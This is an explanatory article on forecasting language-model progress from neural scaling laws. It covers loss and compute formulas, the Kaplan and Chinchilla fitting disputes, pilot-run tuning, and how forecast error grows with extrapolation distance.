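# Forecasting AI Progress from Scaling Laws: When Extrapolation Holds and When It Breaks

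## What a scaling-law forecast claims and what it assumes

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of training runs, that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to the resources used to train it. Developers of large language models use such formulas because a full-sized run costs too much to repeat. They train a series of small models, called pilot runs, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they want to build. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, by Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, likewise describes the practice as predicting the loss of a target model by extrapolating from models that are easier to train. People outside the laboratories often want to use the curve to forecast what future AI systems will be able to do. Inferring ability from prediction error requires many more assumptions, which are easy to leave unstated.

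### Loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain the scoring. The model receives the first three words, and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The average of these scores over all target tokens is the loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity or cross-entropy.

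Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, and their average, the loss, is about 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to an even choice among 2.15 tokens. A very low probability on a correct token raises the loss sharply. If the last probability were 0.01 instead of 0.8, the loss would be 2.23.

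The loss also measures compression. An ideal code uses fewer bits for tokens to which the model assigns higher probability, and a loss of 0.77 corresponds to about 1.1 bits per token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), therefore treats training a predictor and training a compressor as equivalent.

Real loss values are of the same order. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, held out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The difference between GPT-3.5 and that model is only about 0.23, so a forecast error of a few hundredths matters.

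Loss figures from different developers are not directly comparable, because each developer splits text into tokens in its own way. If two models have the same total surprise on a passage, say 100 units, but one tokeniser splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63, even though they predict the passage equally well. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) raises this problem about OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing total surprise by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the distortion.

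### Compute and the curve

The size of a training run depends on the number of parameters, N, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens it processes in training, D, counting repeats. For each token, training takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to make a prediction and roughly four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Compute, C, the total number of operations (FLOP), is therefore about 6ND. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters on any one token, N counts the active ones.

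In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Training a model with a trillion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens would take 10^26 FLOP.

The usual curve is a power law with a floor:

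L(C) = E + A·C^(-α)

Here L(C) is the loss after training with compute C. E is the floor, the loss that the curve approaches but never reaches. A sets the size of the part above the floor, and the exponent α sets how quickly that part shrinks. Move E to the left-hand side and take logarithms, and the formula becomes log(L − E) = log A − α·log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess loss by the same factor, 10^(-α), as Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. With invented values of E = 0.5, A = 80 and α = 0.1, the curve runs like this:

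| Compute (FLOP) | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss above the floor | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Loss | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by less. Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, which is about a thousand times at α = 0.1 and about a million times at α = 0.05.

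On logarithmic axes, only the excess follows a straight line. The loss itself flattens towards E, so extending a straight line through it predicts too low a loss. In the invented case, a line through the losses at 10^20 and 10^22 has a slope of 0.056 instead of 0.1 and predicts a loss of 0.78 at 10^24, when the true value is 0.82. At their pace before 2026, OpenAI's models took nearly two years to improve by that much. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows the same problem in real models. It refits six from Pythia, a public family trained on 300 billion tokens each, and finds that leaving out the floor changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early large study, had no floor in its compute formula, but its authors expected the formula to break down far beyond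 the sizes they had trained.

The meaning of the floor, E, is less settled than the formula suggests. In theory, it is the loss of the best possible predictor, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines it. This loss is above zero because some text is open-ended, and no amount of compute can determine which word a writer will pick next. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) likewise describes E as the entropy of natural text. For a fitted floor, *LLMs on the Line* (2025) uses a narrower definition: the lowest loss a model could reach on one body of text after training on another. A new training mixture can therefore move the floor even when the test text stays the same. The narrower definition is safer for forecasting because it doesn't treat a fitted E as a constant of language.

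A curve in compute alone also assumes that every run, including the large one being forecast, splits its compute between parameters and training tokens by the same rule. The same C can be split in very different ways, and a run can fall short because the model has too few parameters or because it saw too few tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the scaling law a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

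### The stages of a modern system

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text well but makes an awkward assistant.

In post-training, the next stage, developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers or actions and a reward determines how its parameters change. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that RL teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things. He also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

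In use, the model sits inside a scaffold, made up of the prompts, tools, memory and control program around it. A scaffold can change what a system manages to do without changing the model's parameters. For instance, when a long session fills the model's context window (the text it can take in at once), coding tools have usually summarised the work so far and lost details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new arrangement in the company's coding tool Codex, where the model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next. In Raschka's shorthand for the three stages, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness (another word for scaffold) lets the model apply it.

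### The four links

A forecast of useful work from compute depends on four links: compute to loss, loss to the base model's test score, base model to post-trained model, and post-trained model to performance in use. Many forecasts stop earlier, which usually makes them better.

A scaling law describes the link from compute to loss. It assumes a constant pipeline, meaning that the architecture, optimiser, data mixture, training objective, test and tools stay fixed while scale changes. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) survey earlier work in *(Mis)Fitting* and find that studies differ in the equation they fit, the training setup and the optimisation method, any of which can change the fitted law and the conclusions people draw from it. Two teams can therefore each fit their data well and still make different forecasts for the next model.

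Predicting a test score from loss requires a separate relationship, because loss is an average over all tokens and the answer to a test question may depend on very few of them. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting routine phrasing, which does not improve its score on a mathematics test. In his post, for example, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but adds, in the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, that he does not know what they will be. This is compatible with Kaplan's view that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, because general strength is easier to predict than particular skills.

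Post-training can then change how models rank. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Kaplan compares OpenAI models on the AECI in figures that appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. The pattern extends beyond OpenAI's models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that 19 reasoning models with public weights gained 6.9 ECI points a year at a fixed base-model loss. To predict capability from loss, a forecaster has to say how much RL the model will get, and of what kind.

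Performance in use also depends on the scaffold and on inference compute, the computing used to run the trained model, for example for longer reasoning or repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on several measures from about the time reasoning models appeared, but no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five submissions and no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such restrictive conditions. It also notes that more inference compute, heavier RL and reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months, which makes it hard to tell how much of the acceleration came from training and how much from the way the models were run.

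### The form of a conditional forecast

A scaling law supports an if-then statement. With the invented curve from above, and an error range equally invented, a complete one would read:

> If the developer trains a base model with 10^24 FLOP and keeps the pilot runs' architecture, optimiser, data mixture, training objective and parameter-to-token rule, there is a 90% probability that the model's loss on the same held-out text will be between 0.80 and 0.84.

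The sentence specifies the pipeline, the compute, the test and the error range. If any of these were missing, nobody could later determine whether the forecast was right. A loss of 0.87 under those conditions would count against the curve. If the developer had switched to a new data mixture halfway through, the same loss would be little evidence against the curve, because the forecast's conditions would not have been met. A forecast that extends beyond loss must state more conditions: the test format for a base model's score, the post-training for an assistant's score, and the tools and number of attempts for performance in use.

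A calendar trend looks like a scaling law on a chart, but its horizontal axis shows the release date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, plot the losses of 13 OpenAI models this way. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Extending the earlier line would have given a badly wrong forecast for 2026, but the bend does not show that any scaling law failed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied its accumulated research and spare compute all at once. This account is plausible but partly guesswork. Compute, data and methods all change between release dates, and the chart does not separate their effects. Raschka asks for the same plot with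 training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate them.

Trends by date are useful, especially where developers keep their compute figures private. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tests methods that predict benchmark scores directly from compute or release date, as well as methods that first predict an intermediate measure of ability. These forecasts are still conditional on how the agent is set up. Apollo Research's summary of the study gives separate forecasts for lightly and heavily optimised scaffolds, tools and prompts.

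An unconditional prediction has no "if". Pachocki makes a tentative one when he writes, as overfeed.news reports, that a similar avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. A loss curve alone can't provide such a date. The forecaster would also need to know how likely it is that somebody will pay for the compute by then, and whether the pipeline will stay the same or improve. Those depend on budgets, chip supply and research luck, and a narrow error band around the fitted curve doesn't make them any less uncertain.

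## Training the small models and fitting the loss curve

Many forecasts go wrong in the pilot runs, before anyone extrapolates, because badly trained models can still fall on a smooth curve. In the best-known case, a misleading fit encouraged developers for about two years to build models far too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

### The procedure

A developer first chooses a grid of model sizes and token budgets. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) used 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, each about 1.4 times as large as the one before. It measured the loss at 12 levels of compute, each double the last.

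The grid has to vary the ratio of tokens to parameters as well as model size. If every pilot run gets 20 tokens per parameter, size and data always rise together, and it is very hard to tell which of the two lowered the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits formulas to runs like these and tests them at other ratios. The mean R² (where 1 is perfect prediction) was 0.78 for the formula most researchers now use and 0.50 for a formula from 2020.

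The next step is to tune the hyperparameters, which are settings that the developer picks and training does not change. They include the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate climbs from near zero) and the batch size (how many tokens go into each update). A scaling law should describe the loss that a well-trained model of each size reaches. If the settings suit the larger pilot models better than the smaller ones, the losses at the small end are too high, the fitted curve is too steep and the forecast is too optimistic.

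The developer then records the final loss of each run. The loss halfway through a long run is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop there, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that models performed clearly worse when the planned learning-rate schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

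These losses go into a formula with one term for size and one for data. Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, made this version standard:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the floor. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training. The developer fits the formula by looking for the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. Hoffmann and colleagues scored the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses with a Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few unusual runs have less influence on the fit. They used a numerical search, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Because such a search can stop before it finds the best values, they ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting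 points.

The last step is to test the fitted curve on larger runs that were kept out of the fit. After fitting their curve, Porian and colleagues trained a 901-million-parameter model with about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly three times the largest budget in their grid. Its loss was 2.943, which matched the predicted trend.

### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed compute budget C between parameters N and training tokens D. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In each analysis, they estimated an exponent a such that the best model size grows as C^a. Since C is about 6ND, the best number of tokens grows as C^(1−a).

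One method uses whole training curves. The team trained each model size four times with schedules of different lengths, smoothed the curves and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. A line fitted to the model sizes of those runs against compute, on logarithmic axes, had a slope of a = 0.50.

The isoFLOP method compares finished runs that used the same amount of compute. For each of nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the team trained models of many sizes, using more tokens for the smaller ones. At each budget, the final losses plotted against model size form a valley. Models to the left of the lowest point have too few parameters, and those to the right were trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each valley, took its lowest point as the best size and got a = 0.49. The parabola is only an approximation because it is symmetric,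 while the valley implied by the loss formula is symmetric on a logarithmic size axis only if α equals β. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in these parabola fits.

The parametric method fits the loss formula to all the final losses and works out the best split with calculus. Replace D with C/(6N), and the loss at a fixed budget becomes

E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

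Adding parameters shrinks the middle term and enlarges the last. The loss is lowest where the two effects balance, at αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N gives a = β/(α + β). If the two exponents are equal, a is one half, and parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues got a = 0.46 this way, close enough to the other two results that they presented all three as agreeing.

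### Two incompatible recommendations

Two years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an OpenAI study led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had estimated a = 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues summarise this as meaning that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Under the DeepMind rule, both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. The gap widens with scale, so that for a thousand times the compute, the OpenAI exponent implies about 150 times the parameters and six or seven times the tokens, while the DeepMind exponent implies about 32 times as much of each.

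Developers mostly followed the earlier advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was trained on the same number of tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on only 270 billion.

Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with Gopher's compute budget should have had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then used that budget to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large public text collection. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, so it takes much less compute to run.

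The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher isn't quite a clean test of the scaling law, because Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. In a smaller experiment, these changes lowered the loss on their own. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also notes that only two comparable runs were available at that scale. A smaller test in the paper, at 10^21 FLOP, is cleaner. It compared a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the best size under the paper's own rule, with a 4.7-billion-parameter model, the best size under OpenAI's rule, using the same batch size and learning rate. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

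### Why the 2020 fit misled

The learning-rate schedule turned out to explain little of the difference between the OpenAI team's results and those of Hoffmann and colleagues, who had reasonably blamed it. The OpenAI team had used one long schedule for all its runs and recorded losses partway through, which made short training look worse than it was.

To find the cause, Porian and colleagues rebuilt the 2020 setup as closely as they could and corrected it one step at a time, in more than 900 training runs. Their starting point was the raw exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before a correction for batch size brought it down to 0.73. The exponent a changed like this on two sets of web text:

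| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each budget | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The largest correction is to include the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The OpenAI team had left this layer out of the compute count, which understated compute by roughly 90% for the smallest models and 10% for the larger ones. Because the error shrinks as models grow, it changes the slope of the fitted line.

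The warm-up caused a similar error. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, which was longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. Those models could reach a decent loss only by training past the warm-up, so the best token count at small budgets came out too high. As a result, the best token count seemed to grow slowly with compute, and most of any added compute seemed to belong in parameters. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the warm-up length in tokens equal to the model's parameter count.

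Finally, the team corrected the optimiser's settings. With batches of about half a million tokens, the smallest models got only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. Smaller batches helped only after the team also raised β2, which controls how heavily the optimiser smooths its record of recent updates. This final setup kept the learning rate constant after warm-up and still reproduced the DeepMind exponent, so reproducing it does not require learning-rate decay. The fit, extended to Chinchilla's compute, gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

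The faulty fits looked as good as the corrected ones. In the reconstruction of the 2020 setup, the power law for model size had an R² of 0.998 on one dataset and 0.999 on the other, compared with 0.998 and 0.997 after all the corrections. The loss curve didn't reveal the errors either, because two of them cancelled. Poor training raised the losses of small models, and leaving out the last layer lowered their apparent compute, so the faulty setup's loss curve lies almost on top of the corrected one.

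Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between the two studies to how they counted parameters. The 2020 study excluded embedding parameters, mainly the table that converts each token into a list of numbers, while the DeepMind study included them. They estimate that embeddings make up half of a model that has 10 million other parameters but only about 5% of one with a billion. When they recalculated the DeepMind law without embeddings, over the range of sizes in the 2020 study, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. Without embeddings, the relationship is no longer strictly a power law, but it looks like one over a short range. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings.

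The two explanations overlap, and both groups found that the schedule matters little to the split. Unlike Pearce and Song, Porian and colleagues identify the warm-up as a cause. They also give the fuller account, because they used about a thousand times as much compute and explain both the raw 0.88 and the adjusted 0.73. Both papers show that counting errors do the most harm in small models, which are what scaling laws are usually fitted to.

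In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their scaling laws would eventually contradict each other. With enough compute, the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed for so few tokens. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that transformers might by then have extracted everything they could from text. Chinchilla, trained two years later, used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within that range. With hindsight, a simpler reading of the contradiction is that the 2020 rule gave large models too little data.

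### Errors in the DeepMind fit

The Chinchilla study corrected OpenAI's rule but made a fitting error of its own. Its parametric method gave an exponent of 0.46, which is close to 0.50 but implies about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, and Chinchilla had 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) tried to repeat this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. DeepMind never released the raw results, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, so they recovered 245 runs from the position and colour of the dots in a chart from DeepMind's paper. The colours gave each run's loss only to within about 0.01.

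Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes. DeepMind's code averaged the errors over all runs when it should have added them up, which made the total so small that the search decided it had finished and stopped early. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. That sounds harmless, but the formula raises the number of tokens to this power, and at 100 billion tokens the rounding inflates the data term by about 13%. The two sets of parameters, without the rounding, are:

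| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | 0.45 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 0.51 |

The corrected fit gives an optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which agrees with DeepMind's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later perturbed the original analysis in several ways and also found that its recommended split of compute between parameters and tokens still held.

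With the corrected numbers, the formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, of which 0.05 comes from limited size and 0.13 from limited data. For Chinchilla it predicts 1.97, with about 0.08 from each source. Too much of Gopher's compute went into increasing its size, when limited size was already adding little to the loss. DeepMind's own parameters would give Chinchilla a loss of 1.92, so a coding error and a stalled search were enough to move the forecast by 0.05, with the same formula and largely the same data.

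The stalled search also made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would require around 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had fewer than 500. Each time the team refitted a random sample of the runs to estimate the error, the search stopped early and barely moved from its starting point, so all the answers came out alike. At 10^26 FLOP, the corrected fit is compatible with anything from 4 tokens per parameter, which means a model of 2 trillion parameters, to 40, which means one of about 650 billion.

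### How small the pilot runs can be

These cases might suggest that small models are untrustworthy, and a survey supports that view. Li and colleagues reviewed more than 50 scaling-law papers and found that many omit details needed to repeat the fit. They also varied the fitting choices, using public checkpoints and models they had trained, and found that the results were sensitive to those choices. They offer a checklist for reporting a fit but no procedure for producing one, because no known procedure guarantees a good fit. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that Li and colleagues also found laws built on models of 100 million parameters or less to be unreliable, and they set out to discover why.

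Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, fitted the standard loss formula to models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They checked their choices on models of 67 and 134 million parameters and kept the 268-million size for the final test. They drew each configuration's batch size, learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and three other settings at random from wide ranges, and tried more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes.

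They then simulated less tuning. With only 4 configurations per model size, they saw no scaling law, and with 16 the points were still too noisy to fit. With 64, the law appeared but predicted the larger models' results poorly, and with 256 it became accurate. Few researchers try nearly that many configurations, which would explain why scaling laws fitted to small models have such a poor record.

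Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of finding at least one configuration that good at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. A researcher who makes the same few tries at every size will tend to get worse results for the small models than they could achieve, which will bend the fitted curve.

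Other choices affected the law's accuracy but did not determine whether it worked. Picking the best settings separately for each token budget, as well as for each model size, halved the mean squared error on the test models. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut that error by 98%. Forcing α and β to be equal slightly improved predictions for the test models but worsened them for the validation models. Six ways of counting parameters all produced reasonable laws.

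The studies measured different things, which is why two of these results seem to clash with the earlier diagnosis that counting mattered a great deal and decay hardly at all. Porian and colleagues, like Pearce and Song, tracked how the best split of compute changes with scale, whereas Lourie and colleagues scored predictions of the loss itself. A constant learning rate can leave the best split almost unchanged and still distort the loss values. Decay also lowered the loss substantially in Porian and colleagues' runs, and the benefit grew with compute. Anyone forecasting loss should use decayed runs, even if they use constant-rate runs to choose a model size.

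Small models take so little compute to train that they can be tuned thoroughly. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or about 65,000 at 4 million. Porian and colleagues used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP to search for good settings, slightly more than they used for one of their constant-rate scaling experiments. They estimate that a search limited to models of 57 million parameters or less would have been enough, and would have used a fourteenth of the compute.

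So the survey and the new experiments are compatible. Li and colleagues are right to distrust small-model laws as researchers have usually made them, but training hundreds of configurations per size can remove much of the reason for that distrust. The new evidence is still narrow, because it comes from one family of models and one dataset, and the test models were only eight times as large as the biggest model in the fit. Much further out, independent samples of runs led to widely different floors, and the choice of floor can reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared a transformer design that normalises a layer's input with one that normalises its output. The output-normalising design appeared to win eventually if each design had its own floor, but the input-normalising design stayed ahead if they shared one.

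### Signs of a bad fit

Residuals, the gaps between measured and predicted losses, should scatter around zero without any pattern. With DeepMind's rounded parameters, they weren't centred on zero, which a plot would have shown. A trend in the residuals usually means that the formula has the wrong shape, which more runs of the same kind won't fix. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a hint of this in their own data. Their residuals were larger below 10^21 FLOP, and the line of lowest losses bent slightly, so fits to its first, middle and last thirds had different slopes. They left the bend out of their formula and warned that the best large models might be smaller than it predicted.

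A high R² is weak evidence that a fitted curve will extrapolate well, as the reconstruction of the 2020 setup already showed. In *Skaling* (2026), two variants of one formula had R² values of 0.995 and 0.996 on the same runs, but one had almost four times the other's error on the most distant test points.

Another check is to drop a few runs and fit again. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that had seen fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and had unusually high losses. Including them raises β from 0.37 to 0.45, the floor from 1.82 to 1.89, and B from 2,085 to 12,530 (with a standard error of about 61,650). Since 5 runs out of 245 can move the floor by 0.07, quoting it to three decimals overstates its precision. It also helps to compare the fitted values with the search's starting values. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage* found that in 183 of 900 fits of the 2020 formula, the search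 had adjusted the exponents but left the other two constants at their starting values.

Under-tuned small models are harder to spot because their losses can still follow a smooth trend. One clue is that a small model reaches its best token count during warm-up or just after it. Another is that a power law with a floor fits the loss curve badly. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, only the fully tuned runs followed a power law of this kind well enough to extrapolate. The most direct test is to retrain the smallest model with several times as many configurations. If the best loss drops noticeably, the original points were too high and the slope of the curve was partly due to poor tuning.

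## Extending the loss curve to a larger model

A fit that passes these checks still describes only models that developers have already trained. To forecast the loss of a larger model, the developer puts its compute into the formula. The forecast's reliability depends on how much more compute the new model uses than the pilot runs did, and on what else the developer changes.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

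The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and using no results from the run, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on held-out code from its internal codebase. It fitted a curve to smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve had the form L(C) = aC^b + c, the usual power law in compute C, with a negative exponent b and a floor c. OpenAI reported that it predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" but gave no figure for the error.

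The second forecast was about HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and used pilot models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI took the negative logarithm of each pass rate, averaged over problems and fitted

−average(log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

A problem that the model solves in a tenth of its attempts contributes 2.30 to this average, and one that it solves in half contributes 0.69. As compute grows, the predicted average approaches zero, which would mean that every attempt succeeds. Very low pass rates are hard to estimate, so the fit covered only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts.

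Before training finished, the company registered predictions for all but the 15 hardest problems, sorted into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

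The pilots used "the same methodology" as GPT-4, and the test stayed the same. Outsiders know little else about the pipeline, because OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, its training compute, the dataset and the training method. The charts express compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the report doesn't give the fitted constants. These omissions prevent anyone outside the company from refitting the curve or finding out how many tokens per parameter the pilots received. Readers also learned of the forecast and the result at the same time, and a developer whose forecast had failed would have had less reason to publish it. The GPT-4 case is good evidence that a careful developer can extrapolate loss a long way, but it doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

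### Forecasts that outsiders can check

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, has since made a forecast that is much easier to examine. It trained its Delphi suite of models with one recipe, at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which documents one of these models, lists what stayed fixed: the architecture, the optimiser, the mixture of web text, code and mathematical writing, the tokeniser, the numerical precision and the rule for setting the learning rate. The team used runs of up to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to register a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, which required about 300 times as much compute as the largest of those runs. The model's final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

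*Meta Models* (2026) provides an outside check. It used 81 of Delphi's small runs to predict the loss of seven larger ones: three at 10^21 FLOP, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23. Marin's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average. The standard Chinchilla formula, fitted to the small runs, was off by 0.149, about eight times as much, so good pilot data did not guarantee a good forecast. Marin's error on the largest run was only 0.2%, or about 0.005 for a loss between 2 and 3, which is well below its average error. If both figures refer to the same test text, the forecast was less accurate on average for the smaller models than for the largest, and its accuracy at 10^23 FLOP was partly luck.

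In spring 2026, Marin tried again with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The model has 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active on any one token. The team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before the run, and the actual loss was lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). A lower loss than expected is good news for the developer, but it is still a forecasting error that needs to be explained before the next extrapolation.

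### Why the error grows with distance

Even if the power law is exactly right, its constants are estimates. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the predicted loss above the floor at r times the compute of the largest pilot run is wrong by a factor of r^0.01, or about 2% at ten times the compute and 7% at a thousand times. Zhao and Ren describe this as uncertainty that grows with logarithmic distance. They add that uncertainty about the floor is tied to uncertainty about the other two constants, and that this usually causes larger errors.

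In an invented example, the pilot runs span a factor of 100 in compute, and there are two candidate curves for their losses. Curve A has a floor of 1.70, a loss 0.50 above that floor at the largest pilot run, and an exponent of 0.150. Curve B has a floor of 1.60, a loss 0.60 above that floor at the same run, and an exponent of 0.131. The table shows the total loss on each curve, with compute given as a multiple of the largest pilot run's.

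| Compute | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 2.698 | 2.406 | 2.200 | 2.054 | 1.951 | 1.877 | 1.826 |
| Curve B | 2.697 | 2.411 | 2.200 | 2.044 | 1.928 | 1.843 | 1.780 |
| Gap | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.046 |

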